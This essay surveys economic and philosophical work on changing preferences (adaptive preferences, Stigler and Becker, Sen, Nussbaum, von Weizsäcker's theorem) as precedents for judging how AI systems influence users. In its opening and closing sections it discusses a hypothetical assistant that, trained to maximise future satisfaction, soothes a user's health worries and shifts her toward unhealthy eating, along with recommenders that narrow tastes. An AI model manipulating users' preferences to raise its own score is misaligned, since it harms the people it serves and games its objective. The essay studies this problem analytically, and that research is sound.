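# Changing preferences in philosophy and economics as precedents for evaluating AI influence

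## Preferences that change, and why an AI system's objective depends on them

Preference change is a change in how a person ranks their options. Economists and philosophers have argued for decades about how to judge a choice or a policy when the preferences used to judge it are changing. AI researchers have met the same problem, because a system that gives people what they want can also change what they want.

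*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse any request for unhealthy food that she might make later. Later, she asks it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant must either override her current request or break an instruction she gave for exactly this situation. Philosophers would say that two of Alice's temporal selves disagree. A temporal self is a person at one time, with the preferences held at that time, and the term does not assume that Alice is several people. Whoever designs the assistant has to decide whether to count the earlier Alice's evaluation, the later Alice's, or some combination of the two.

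Carroll and colleagues then add to the story that the developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health raises her satisfaction more than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes them and supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, but the earlier Alice would have been horrified and called it manipulation. Her request for fast food may be identical in both versions, and under a rule based only on what Alice wants each day, the two requests would be treated the same. Anyone who thinks they deserve different treatment believes that the cause of a change in preferences matters.

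Measuring an assistant's influence on Alice also requires a baseline for comparison. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has influenced someone if the person's preferences develop differently from how they would have developed had the system done nothing. By this inaction baseline, the soothing assistant had no influence on Alice's preferences if she would have drifted back to burgers in the same way without it. If we instead compared her with how she was on the first day, we would attribute a large change to the assistant even if it had no effect. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the inaction baseline is hard to apply in practice, because it is unclear what "doing nothing" means for a system that someone already uses every day.

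### Preferences, rewards and welfare

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers, and the numbers can also express how strong a preference is. One person might give tea 10 and coffee 9, while another gives tea 10 and coffee 1. Both prefer tea, but the second person loses much more when the tea runs out and only coffee is left, if the two people's scales can be compared, which is a separate problem.

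A reward function also consists of numbers, but developers train an AI system to maximise them and often estimate them from people's choices or ratings. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function at a given time as the output of the best available reward-learning technique when applied to the person in their state of mind at that time. The numbers therefore reflect anything that affects the person's answers, including false beliefs, hunger and temptation. Such a technique can infer that people "prefer" clickbait because they click on it, or that a weak chess player is trying to lose.

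An objective is the complete rule that scores an AI system's behaviour over time, including whose evaluation counts and when. Two assistants could both know exactly what Alice wants on every day of her life and still treat her differently, because one scores each day as she sees it on that day and the other scores her whole life as she sees it at the end. Carroll and colleagues compare eight formal objectives. Measuring Alice's preferences more accurately would not tell us which one to use.

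Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. On a common view, a life goes better as more of the person's preferences are satisfied. *Preference change and interpersonal comparisons of welfare* (Voorhoeve, 2006) was written for a volume about this view. The view needs a standard for telling which preferences contribute to welfare. That need becomes acute when preferences change, because the same dinner can satisfy the preferences a person had earlier and frustrate the ones they have now.

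### What counts as a change in what someone wants

The assistant would receive the same second request from Alice in each of four cases, but only in the last have her wants changed. In the first, she has new information. Her doctor has told her that the laboratory mixed up the samples and she is perfectly well, but she cares about her health as much as ever. In the second, she has had a bad day, and the mood will be gone by morning. In the third, her circumstances have changed, perhaps because she is stuck at a motorway stop at midnight, where the choice is fast food or nothing. In the fourth, her beliefs and mood are the same as before and her kitchen is full, but she cares less about her health than she used to.

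Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change* (2023) distinguishes derived preferences from fundamental ones. A derived preference depends on another preference and some information. For example, someone who wants to win the lottery starts to prefer the ticket in the left hand after learning that it is the winner. A fundamental preference doesn't depend on any other preference. Dietrich and List's *A model of non-informational preference change* describes a change in a fundamental preference, in which a person stops caring about how options affect poverty and starts to attend to luxury, while still remembering everything they knew about poverty.

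Information can also cause changes in preference that are not derived. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine an outgoing person who receives a letter about the death of someone they love and loses all taste for company. The news changes the person, but it gives them no reason to think parties are worse than they had supposed. Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, separates these possibilities formally. In his most restrictive model, every change in preference comes from new information. A wider model also allows the person's prior beliefs to change, and the widest allows fundamental desires to change as well.

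This distinction is hard for an AI developer to apply. Carroll and colleagues think that a person who declines breakfast because they have just eaten it should generally not count as having a new reward function, nor should a person who has only changed their beliefs. But they leave the boundary open, because today's techniques cannot reliably separate preferences from everything else that shapes an answer. Even a developer who modelled Alice's beliefs separately would still face a value judgement, because they would need an objective that does not reward the assistant for making those beliefs worse.

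### Where the changes come from

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, name habit, mood, social influence, maturation and changes in the environment as reasons why tastes shift. Habit and satiation have opposite effects on desire. Baucells and Sarin, in *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation*, observe that a rich dinner loses its appeal after a heavy lunch, and a trip to Hawaii may lose some of its appeal for a person who went last year. Satiation wears off, at a speed that depends on the good, while habit accumulates, so that a person comes to need a former luxury to feel normal. With maturation, a child who wanted to be a firefighter can become an adult who is content as a tax accountant. Friends can make smoking more attractive to a teenager without providing any information about cigarettes. Some changes are motivated,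 in that a person comes to want something else because the old want was painful to keep. The second version of Alice's story is an example, since giving up the goal ends an unpleasant worry.

Bodily states are the easiest source to study, because they come and go within a day. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, asked office workers to choose a snack they would receive a week later. Some chose late in the afternoon, when they were hungry, and others just after lunch. The snack was due at one of the same two times. The table shows the share who picked an unhealthy snack.

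| | Snack due when hungry | Snack due after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Chose while hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Chose just after lunch | 56% | 26% |

Loewenstein and colleagues interpret the 78% and the 26% as people's real tastes when hungry and when full, a difference of 52 percentage points. Workers who had just eaten shifted their choices by only 30 points when choosing for a hungry afternoon, and hungry workers shifted theirs by 36 when choosing for a time when they would be full. Both groups correctly predicted the direction of the change but underestimated its size, even though hunger is a familiar experience.

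Loewenstein and colleagues call this error projection bias and give it a simple form. Let u(c, s) be the utility of consuming c in state s, where the state stands for whatever fixes a person's tastes at the time: hunger, mood, an addiction. A person now in state s′ who tries to predict the utility of c in a future state s arrives at

(1 − α) · u(c, s) + α · u(c, s′)

where α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the forecast is correct, and at 1 the person expects future tastes to equal present ones. If crisps are worth 10 to a hungry person and 2 to a full one, and α is 0.4, then somebody who has just had lunch predicts that they will be worth 6.8 when hunger returns.

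A person's earlier evaluation may differ from their later one because of a forecasting error as well as a change in tastes. People who are not on dialysis predict that life on dialysis would have a quality of 0.39, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Patients on dialysis report 0.56. Loewenstein and colleagues attribute a large part of such gaps to people's failure to foresee how well they will adapt. They also cite work in which more precise scales widened the gaps, which counts against the possibility that patients simply use the scale differently. But a forecasting error in the earlier evaluation is not enough reason to prefer the later one, because a person can also adapt by ceasing to hope for much.

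### Why economists held tastes fixed

Economists noticed all this long ago and mostly set it aside. Alfred Marshall remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. He did not consider this an exception to his law of diminishing marginal utility, because the law allows no time for a man's character or tastes to change. Assuming fixed tastes kept the theory simple, because learning then had to explain every change of mind. Many economists also used "preference" as shorthand for patterns of choice and took no interest in the chooser's mental states. This neglect lasted long enough that in 2009 a publisher could still advertise Grüne-Yanoff and Hansson's *Preference Change* as the first book on the subject. Hargreaves Heap (2024), in *What to Do about Preference Change?*, calls it a "blind spot" that causes problems for both economists' explanations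 and their advice.

*De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) argues that tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, "will be there next year, too" and are the same for everyone. On this view, an economist who sees behaviour change should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes. Economists had usually read the Latin phrase, which means "there is no disputing about tastes", differently. They took it to mean that once they had traced behaviour to a difference in tastes, they could leave the rest to psychologists.

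In Stigler and Becker's account, households get utility from things they value for their own sake, which they produce using the goods they buy, their time and their skill. Stigler and Becker call these things commodities and hold that tastes for them never change. Marshall's music lover, for example, values music appreciation, which he produces from hours of listening and the skill he has built up through past listening. Suppose that he needed two hours to get one unit of appreciation as a beginner, and that after some years he needs one. The price of a unit, measured in his time, has halved, so he consumes more of it. His friends think he has acquired a taste for music, but Stigler and Becker attribute the increase to the lower price and hold that his taste is unchanged.

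Heroin has the opposite effect: each use reduces the person's capacity to produce "euphoria", so the same amount of euphoria takes more heroin. A user whose demand for euphoria barely falls as it becomes harder to produce will take more heroin and get less euphoria. Becker later developed this idea into the theory of rational addiction. A shopper may habitually return to the same supplier to save the effort of searching and deciding again. Older people adapt less to a new environment because they have fewer years to benefit from the effort. In fashion, the commodity is social distinction, which requires novelty, so people must keep changing their clothes even if their desire for distinction stays the same.

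Stigler and Becker state their thesis in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can be read as the claim that tastes really are stable and nearly uniform, and they do call their hypothesis "an assertion about the world". It can also be read as the claim that economists should proceed as though tastes were stable and nearly uniform. They describe their central task as showing that "one may usefully treat tastes as stable", and they propose to choose between assumptions by comparing how useful their results are.

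The thesis is hard to believe as a factual claim. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that a model with stable preferences can fit someone's behaviour without being true of that person. Heroin and growing up both change the brain, so if preferences are brain states, it would be surprising if either left all the fundamental ones unchanged. The thesis is easier to defend as advice on method, because "tastes changed" can be used to explain almost anything, and an economist who settled for it would never have noticed the role of social distinction in fashion. But explanations that use commodities such as euphoria need their own assumptions, and Bradley objects that these may be as ad hoc as the changes in taste they replace.

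Neither reading settles whether to listen to the earlier or the later Alice. *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics* (1985) points out that tastes, together with expectations, explain what people choose, and that tastes also supply the standard by which welfare economists judge an arrangement. Stigler and Becker's argument is about explaining choices, so even if their assumption helps predict what Alice orders, it doesn't justify saying that she is better off.

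Even if the factual reading were true, it would not be enough, as Stigler and Becker's treatment of advertising shows. They say an advertisement works by making a household believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that it gets more of a commodity from the advertised product. The perceived price falls either way, and the household may buy more. Whether the household is better off depends on whether the belief is true, which the price alone does not reveal. One could describe Alice the same way, as someone who always wanted peace of mind and whose assistant lowered its price. That description might fit every meal she orders without changing how relevant the earlier Alice's horror is.

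In one remark about welfare, Stigler and Becker write that a person who uses heroin after accurately anticipating its harms has more utility than they would if someone prevented the use. This follows if the person's utility function is fixed and their foresight is accurate, but Loewenstein and colleagues expect people who are not addicted to underestimate the power of addiction.

AI developers could make the same move by including Alice's state of mind in the description of the world and writing a single reward function that takes it as an input, so that formally her reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues reply that this approach either scores each moment by the preferences Alice has at that moment or leaves open the question of whose evaluation counts. They argue that the first option answers that question poorly, because it can reward a system for changing her preferences.

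Philosophers and economists have proposed many answers. Each of the seven cases below presents either a definite rule for evaluating lives or policies while preferences change, or a problem precise enough to test such a rule. The cases also cover different causes of change, including deprivation, consumption, the passage of time, a life-altering experience and deliberate steering by a government, so we can test a rule that works for one cause against the others.

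## Contentment under deprivation and the idea of adaptive preferences

A person can be content because life is going well, or because they have stopped expecting it to get better. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that a measure of welfare based on satisfaction gives the same score in both cases. *The Standard of Living* (1985), the text of two of Sen's Cambridge lectures, describes someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, political propaganda or cultural pressure has taught to be satisfied. Sen agreed that happiness is valuable but denied that it is the only thing that is, because this person would then have a high standard of living.

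Sen's *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987) explains how people get into this state. Those who see no way out take pleasure in small mercies and reduce their desires to what seems feasible. This is a sensible way to avoid disappointment, but it hides their deprivation from anyone who measures happiness or fulfilled desires. Their acceptance can also help sustain the arrangement. A wife who thinks only of her family's welfare will not complain that she gets less food and medical care than her husband. Some researchers had found that rural Indian women could not understand a question about their own welfare, and concluded that the notion of personal welfare did not apply to them. Sen responded with evidence about death rates. India had about 93 women for every 100 men, and he calculated that it would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio had matched Africa's.

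### The survey of widows and widowers

Sen also used a health survey of Singur, near Calcutta, that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out in 1944, just after a great famine in Bengal. According to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development*, 45.6% of the widowers rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with only 2.5% of the widows. None of the widows chose "indifferent", which Sen considered the more subjective label. Yet Indian widows tend to be especially badly off in health and nutrition.

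The gap is huge, but it does not measure resignation. The argument depends on inferring these widows' real health from the condition of Indian widows in general. Some of the gap may also come from the men because, as Nussbaum remarks, people who are used to being pampered may be unusually discontented once the person who pampered them has gone. Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, point out that the person answering an Indian health survey need not be the one who is ill, so relatives may have spoken for some of the widows.

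Later surveys give mixed evidence. Kerala has the highest literacy and longevity of any Indian state but also by far the most reported illness, while very little is reported in Bihar, which has poor schools and clinics. Sen argued that this is because people need education and medical care to recognise that they are ill. But comparisons of individuals often show the opposite pattern. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a study in which the odds of reporting a recent sickness were 2.5 times as high for Indians with no education as for those with post-secondary education. Their own analysis of a 2014 survey also found more reported illness among people of lower social and economic status.

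These results don't refute Sen, because if poor people are much sicker than rich people, they could report more illness and still underreport it. Testing this would require giving the same people both a questionnaire and a clinical examination, and Srinivasan and colleagues say researchers have yet to establish how the two are linked.

Sen held that undernourishment is bad for a person whether or not she minds it, so his moral claim does not depend on the survey. He proposed judging lives by capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do or be, such as being well nourished, reading and writing, or appearing in public without shame.

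Satisfaction can mislead even when a person's preferences have not changed. Sen's lectures give an abstract example of this, to which numbers are added here. Suppose a woman receives a small food ration one year and a large one the next. In the first year, the small ration gives her 8 units of satisfaction and the large one would have given her 10. In the second year everything pleases her less, so the large ration gives her 6 and the small one would have given her 4. She prefers the large ration in both years, and by that standard she is better off in the second, but her satisfaction has fallen from 8 to 6. An interviewer could clear this up by asking which ration she would rather have, but that would not help if she had stopped wanting the larger one.

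### Elster's fox

In La Fontaine's version of the fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes high on a trellis, cannot reach them, and declares them too green. The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), uses the fox to raise a problem for utilitarianism, the view that social choices should satisfy people's wants as far as possible. A utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the fox from the grapes, since he thinks they are sour anyway. But he thinks so because he is convinced that he can't have them. His exclusion produced the preference, so the preference can hardly justify the exclusion. Elster calls preferences formed in this way adaptive. (The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker gives the same name to something else, tastes that shift towards what a person already consumes.)

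Elster counts a fox's mistaken belief that ripe grapes are unripe as wishful thinking, which changes how the fox sees its situation but not what it wants. In a purer case of adaptive preference, the fox knows the grapes are sweet but no longer wants them. Nussbaum doubts that desires can be separated so cleanly from how someone sees the situation, because she thinks wanting something involves seeing it as good.

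In the purer case, Elster is suspicious of how the fox came to his preference. A process he neither chose nor noticed adjusted his wants to what he could get. Stoics and Buddhists who train themselves not to want what they cannot have may end up with the same wants, but Elster does not count their preferences as adaptive, because they shaped their characters deliberately. He also excludes the preferences of people who have deliberately narrowed their own options and of people whose desires someone else has manipulated. He contrasts adaptive preferences with autonomous ones, which the person has reflected on and has chosen or at least endorsed.

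Learning can also change what people want, and Elster distinguishes it from adaptation by asking whether the change would reverse. Someone who prefers the city or the country depending on where they currently live has adapted. Someone who has tried both and learned that they like the country better would probably still prefer it after moving back to the city, because they would still know what they learned.

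Elster also proposes a test that an outsider could apply. If someone wants to do something and is free either to do it or not to do it, Elster holds that necessity cannot have shaped the want. For example, if the fox could reach the grapes and still didn't want them, necessity would not explain his preference.

A preference can outlast the conditions that produced it. Suppose a free clinic opens in a village, and a woman who has gone without medicine for forty years still stays at home when she is ill. Her preference passes a test that requires only the freedom to do otherwise, because she could now go to the clinic. The more thoroughly someone has adapted, the more likely they are to pass this test, so it is worst at detecting the strongest cases of adaptation.

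Nussbaum thinks that Elster's account also condemns too much. Children who would like to fly like birds drop the wish after a while and are probably better off for it. She once wanted to be the best opera singer in the world and gave that up. Elster suggests measuring a person's autonomy by how many things they want to do but are not free to do, and by that measure she became less autonomous. She suspects him of a romantic attachment to striving. His real concern was with people under feudalism who did not aspire to political equality, and she argues that he cannot distinguish their case from hers without a theory of what people are entitled to.

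### Tests by content, by reflection and by conversation

Nussbaum therefore judges a preference by what it is about. Her list of central capabilities includes bodily integrity, literacy and equal political rights. When a society chooses its basic political principles, she would discount a habitual preference to go without something on the list but count an equally habitual preference to have it. Opera stardom is not on the list, so there is no need to worry when people give it up.

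Nussbaum's examples include Jayamma, a labourer at an Indian brick kiln, who accepted lower pay than men for heavier work because that was how things were. Nussbaum also talked with women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they had not considered themselves malnourished or their surroundings unsanitary.

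The fable of the fox and the grapes doesn't fit these women well, because they had never wanted what they lacked. Strohmaier and Messerli observe that if a person need not rank every pair of options, coming to rank a pair for the first time is also a change of preference. Something like this seems to have happened in Andhra Pradesh. After the programme, the women demanded clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker, and they would not have chosen to go back.

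Nussbaum relies on that last fact when critics ask who gave her the authority to write the list. She rejects both the view that every existing preference counts equally and the view that people's desires have no bearing on what is good for them. She argues that her list largely agrees with what people want once they are informed and nobody is intimidating them. That agreement makes the list less of an imposition, but it also brings back the problem of adaptation. *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, a textbook section published by LibreTexts, acknowledges that the capability approach sometimes amounts to an account of welfare as the fulfilment of desires. If people's desires help to decide which capabilities matter, so will desires that deprivation has shaped.

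Other philosophers prefer to avoid a list and appeal to autonomy, asking whether a person has examined where a desire came from and still endorses it. Nussbaum replies that such procedures give sensible answers only when their designers slip in their own values. She discusses Richard Brandt, who hoped to remove irrational desires by making people aware of their causes. One of his examples is a wealthy man who grew up fatherless in the Depression and still eats stale bread and buys second-hand clothes. Here, early deprivation has strengthened a desire rather than suppressed it. Brandt predicts that the man's excessive wish to save would shrink if he understood its origin. But judging how much saving is excessive requires some idea of how to live.

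In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader judges preferences partly by their content. She calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, if it formed under conditions that were bad for flourishing, and if the person might well give it up after reflecting under better conditions. An aid worker who meets such a preference has reason to be suspicious and should then work out with the person what is going on. Khader distrusts the autonomy accounts because many women who seem to accept their deprivation are making shrewd bargains among bad options. Telling them that their choices are not really their own insults them and gives officials an excuse not to listen.

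A woman in a poor household might prefer, after careful thought, to eat last and least, because the family lives on her husband's wage, which depends on his strength, and because her in-laws respect her for the sacrifice. Elster has no reason to call her preference adaptive, because no unconscious process produced it and she would eat more if there were plenty of food. Her preference also passes a test of reflective endorsement. Nussbaum would give her acceptance of hunger no weight in deciding what the state must guarantee. Khader would treat the hunger as a warning sign and talk to her. The conversation might show that she values her health as much as anyone does, and that what needs to change is what she would lose by eating more.

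I find it hard to see how a test that looks only inside her head could reach that conclusion.

### When adapting is reasonable

Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many of the preferences philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. A runner with a ruined knee who takes up swimming and comes to love it has adapted to having fewer options, and she would gain nothing by pining for marathons. Bruckner separates good adaptations from bad ones by the person's own appraisal of the preference. This test works well for the swimmer but less well for Jayamma, because whatever led her to accept the wage may also have led her to approve of accepting it.

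In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017), Rosa Terlazzo argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from one temporal standpoint and good for them from another. For example, a girl's upbringing might leave her wanting nothing beyond keeping house. At ten, she would have been better off with an upbringing that led her to want other things. At fifty, keeping house may be the best life for her, because everything she now cares about is connected with it. Terlazzo relies on transformative experiences, which change what a person cares about in ways they could not have known beforehand.

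Her view explains why a government might change how girls are educated without trying to re-educate their grandmothers. It is less helpful for deciding whether to keep shaping people's preferences, because both standpoints apply to that decision.

Some critics object to the idea of adaptive preferences because of what it allows governments to do. *Amartya Sen as Paternalist*, published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, compares Sen with the paternalists who explain away people's taste for fatty food as a cognitive bias. In both cases, an expert sets aside what people choose in favour of what they supposedly really want. Nussbaum answers in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) that the political goal is capability, not functioning. A state should make sure everyone can get enough food, but anyone who wants to may still fast. She claims only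 that this avoids the problem "to some extent".

Offering people an option leaves the choice to them, but the programme in Andhra Pradesh went further and set out to change how the women saw their lives. For such cases, Nussbaum also borrows an argument from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that existing laws already shape what people want. People value an object more once they own it, for example, so laws about who owns what affect their preferences. A government that leaves preferences alone therefore isn't neutral, because it protects the preferences its own laws helped to create. This weakens the case for leaving things as they are, but it doesn't justify replacing those preferences with whatever ones officials choose.

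### People who become disabled

Disability is the literature's hardest case. In a passage that Nussbaum quotes, Sen says that when a person cannot get enough nourishment, or cannot lead a normal life because of "some handicap", the failure matters in itself and not only because the person is dissatisfied. Yet many people who become disabled say that their lives are good, such as the dialysis patients who rated their lives more highly than other people expected.

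When disabled people say they are content, their contentment looks adaptive by Elster's description, because their options have narrowed and their wants have often followed without any deliberate plan. But dismissing what they say for this reason would mean trusting people who have never lived with a disability over people who have. Elizabeth Barnes, in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), objects that the dismissal begs the question, because it assumes that disability makes a life worse, and the testimony is evidence about whether it does.

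There are still ways to tell a resigned widow from a contented wheelchair user. One is to ask whether the person has experienced the alternative. John Stuart Mill defended liberty partly by arguing that people who have lived both with and without it prefer having it. Someone who became disabled as an adult has also lived both ways, although they may misremember life before the disability. A widow who has never had proper medical care has nothing to compare her situation with. A person's other desires also matter. Someone who is happy with their life but furious about the lack of ramps at the station has clearly not given up hoping.

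Satisfaction and preference can also differ here, as they did with the food rations, since a patient may enjoy life on dialysis and still want a transplant. Terlazzo's two standpoints explain how it can be reasonable, as most people already believe, both to wear a seat belt to avoid paralysis and to believe a paralysed woman who says that her life is as good as it ever was.

None of this gives a general rule for when to trust what people say about their own lives. Disabled people's contentment is good evidence about how their lives are going, while the widows' answers are poor evidence about their health. We can only tell this by knowing a good deal about both groups besides how satisfied they are.

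### What carries over to AI

Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helps "to induce, intensify, or narrow". High satisfaction scores would then be as uninformative as the fox's indifference to grapes. The work on adaptive preferences gives a reason to examine how users formed their preferences and which options the system removed.

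Suppose a music service stops recommending jazz to a listener who used to enjoy it, and a year later she never asks for it. The service could run Elster's test by recommending jazz again for a month. If she returns to it, her indifference probably depended on its absence. If she doesn't, the test does not show whether she has learned that she likes other music better or is like the woman who stays away from the clinic.

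Developers cannot get a better measure from existing theory. *Three Analyses of Sour Grapes* says that logicians' formal models of preference change had not given "a firm handle" on adaptive preferences, and proposes three models of its own. Developers could use Nussbaum's list to detect an assistant that left people malnourished or illiterate, but most of what a recommender system changes, such as tastes in music, is too minor to be on it.

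The theory also barely covers deliberate attempts to shape preferences. Nobody built the trellis to change the fox's mind, and Elster treats deliberate manipulation as a separate subject. The closest precedent is Mill's account of marriage, which Nussbaum discusses at length. Mill wrote that men wanted in a wife "not a forced slave but a willing one", and that they used the whole force of education to get one. They worked to produce women's contentment because they benefited from it. The assistant that soothed Alice's worries about her health falls somewhere between the trellis and Mill's husbands. It changed what she wanted because doing so raised the score it was trained to maximise, though its developers may never have intended this.

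## Von Weizsäcker's theorem on welfare when tastes follow consumption

Unlike Elster and Nussbaum, who looked for reasons to discount some preferences, Carl Christian von Weizsäcker set out to say whether one situation is better than another without discounting any preferences, even those produced by habit.

Economists judge an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, but the economy also helps to form those preferences. Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, compares them to a measuring rod whose length changes with the table it is supposed to measure. He thinks economists, including Stigler and Becker, stubbornly assumed that tastes are fixed because they saw no other way to judge an economy solely by what individuals want. He proposes instead to find the rule by which preferences change, because a rod that changes by a known rule can still measure.

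The economist John Harsanyi addressed variable tastes in 1953, but his approach requires comparing the utility a person gets under one set of tastes with the utility they would get under another. Suppose someone who loved coffee now loves tea. Her choices cannot show whether tea gives her more utility than coffee once did, because she makes each choice with the tastes she has at the time. Von Weizsäcker wanted to use only the rankings people make with their tastes at the time. He proved a first result in 1971, for a world with two goods. Von Weizsäcker (2005) recalls in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* that many theorists believed the result would not extend to more goods, and that nobody followed it up.

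### The condition and the improvement sequences

Suppose a person consumes the same basket of goods for so long that their tastes settle. Von Weizsäcker's condition compares the tastes that two baskets, x and y, would produce in this way:

If a person who is used to x prefers y to x, they will still prefer y to x once they are used to y.

The same must hold with "likes at least as much as" in place of "prefers", and both versions must hold for every pair of baskets. For example, someone who lives in Berlin and would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there and settling in. We call this condition "status-quo-favouring" here to distinguish von Weizsäcker's sense of "adaptive" from Elster's. Fixed tastes satisfy it trivially, so von Weizsäcker's theory includes the traditional one as a special case.

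The condition also permits a person to prefer Berlin when used to Berlin and Paris when used to Paris. An economist asked which city is better for such a person could apparently only advise them to stay where they are. Von Weizsäcker instead asks whether a series of smaller changes, each of which the person welcomes at the time, leads from one city to the other. An improvement sequence is a finite chain of consumption baskets in which the person, once used to each basket, prefers the next. In the simplest version of his model, tastes adjust fully to consumption after one period.

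His Improvement Axiom states that people, given the choice, prefer an improvement sequence to staying at its starting point, provided they expect that no such sequence will bring them back to where it began. The proviso matters because few people would value a series of improvements that ended at the first basket. He considers the axiom weak, and it is the only place where he evaluates anything across a change of tastes.

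### Tea and coffee

Von Weizsäcker's example has two goods, which could be tea and coffee. Let z be the ratio of tea to coffee that a woman drinks, w a weighted average of her past ratios, and p the price of tea relative to coffee. Her demand is

z = b · w^μ · p^(−1/γ)

Here b is a constant, μ (at least 0 and below 1) measures how strongly her past drinking shapes her tastes, and 1/γ measures how readily she swaps one drink for the other while her tastes stay the same. If prices stay constant, w catches up with z, and her long-run demand is

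z = b^(1/(1−μ)) · p^(−1/(γ(1−μ)))

When γ = 2, μ = ½ and b = 1, she settles at equal amounts of tea and coffee if their prices are equal. If tea then falls to a quarter of the price of coffee, she at first drinks twice as much tea as coffee. This makes her fonder of tea, and the ratio of tea to coffee gradually climbs towards four.

With these numbers, if she is used to T cups of tea and C cups of coffee a week, she ranks an offer of t cups of tea and c cups of coffee by the score T/t + C/c, where lower is better. (The paper prints the ratio of the weights on the two goods as b · w^μ, but that expression has to be raised to the power γ to produce the demand function above.) Her usual basket always scores 2, so she accepts any offer that scores less.

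| Used to | Offer | Score | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 teas, 4 coffees | 20 teas, 2 coffees | 2.20 | No |
| 4 teas, 4 coffees | 8 teas, 3 coffees | 1.83 | Yes |
| 8 teas, 3 coffees | 20 teas, 2 coffees | 1.90 | Yes |

She refuses the jump but accepts the same change in two steps, with time to form a habit in between. Further steps that she accepts can't lead her back to 4 and 4, because each one raises the number of teas multiplied by the number of coffees, here from 16 to 24 to 40, and returning would require a step that lowered it. The product rises because two positive numbers that add up to less than 2 have a product below 1, so if T/t + C/c is below 2, T·C is smaller than t·c.

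This product is an example of what von Weizsäcker calls a quasi-utility function, V. Its ranking of baskets does not depend on what she is currently used to. She can reach any basket with a higher V through steps that she welcomes, if the steps are small enough, but no series of steps that she welcomes leads to a basket with a lower V. Her long-run demand is the affordable basket with the highest V, which at the lower price of tea has four teas for every coffee.

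### The theorems, and why a sequence cannot circle back

The general result needs three assumptions. Continuity means that a tiny change in the baskets or in the person's tastes does not overturn a definite preference. Non-satiation means that more of every good is always better. An indifference curve connects baskets that a person likes equally, and regularity means that if the curves of two different tastes pass through the same basket, they either coincide or meet only there.

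Theorem 1 states that, under these assumptions, no improvement sequence returns to its start if preferences are status-quo-favouring. Theorem 2 states a converse. It assumes continuity and non-satiation, and also that no improvement sequence returns to its start and that a person's long-run demand at given prices does not depend on their initial tastes. It follows that preferences are status-quo-favouring and that a function V exists such that V(y) is greater than V(x) exactly when an improvement sequence leads from x to y.

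The proof for two goods shows that if any circle existed, a shorter one would too. The shortest possible circle has two steps, from x to y and back. The condition rules this out by requiring that a person who moved to y because they preferred it still prefer it once they are used to it.

In a circle of more than two steps, some step might give the person more of both goods. They would then have accepted the richer basket one step earlier, so the basket in between can be removed. If there is no such step, every step trades one good for the other, and because the circle closes, the person must at some point move towards tea and then back towards coffee, or the reverse. After moving towards tea, they are fonder of it and want more coffee in return for a cup than they would have wanted before. If they now accept an offer to move back, they would therefore also have preferred that offer to the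 earlier basket, given the tastes they had then, so the basket in between can again be removed. This comparison holds because regularity prevents the two indifference curves involved from crossing again further out. Repeated removal leaves a circle of two steps, which is impossible.

For more than two goods, von Weizsäcker also assumes that whenever an improvement sequence leads from x through y to z, one could also lead from x to z through some mixture of x and z. He defends this as a form of the same conservatism, because the detour through y involves more change. The assumption lets him replace any sequence with one that lies in a plane, where the argument for two goods applies. But he also proves that, given his other assumptions, such a replacement is always possible exactly when sequences do not circle. Much of the conclusion therefore depends on this extra assumption, and resistance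 to change alone would not establish it.

The theorem has a much shorter proof if we assume that happiness can be measured. Suppose a given basket makes a person happiest when they are used to it. Then each step in an improvement sequence raises their happiness, and getting used to the new basket cannot lower it, so they can never return to the basket they started with. Von Weizsäcker offers this argument as an aid to intuition. It relies on the kind of comparison across tastes that Harsanyi needed, which the longer proof is designed to avoid.

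### Three separate options

Von Weizsäcker gives a case with three options and no intermediate ones, in which the condition holds but people still cycle through the options.

| Used to | Ranks first | Ranks second | Ranks third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

People used to A and people used to B both prefer B to A. People used to B and people used to C both prefer C to B. People used to C and people used to A both prefer A to C. The condition therefore holds for every pair, and each of the three rankings is consistent. Yet A, B, C, A is an improvement sequence. The proof fails here because it requires a continuous range of baskets. If A, B and C were three professions, there might be no mixture of A and C to pass through.

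An influencer could profit from these preferences repeatedly. Suppose the person would pay €10 for each move they prefer in the table. The influencer sells them a move from A to B, waits until they are used to B, sells them C, waits again and sells them A. The person is then back at A with €30 less and ready to buy B again.

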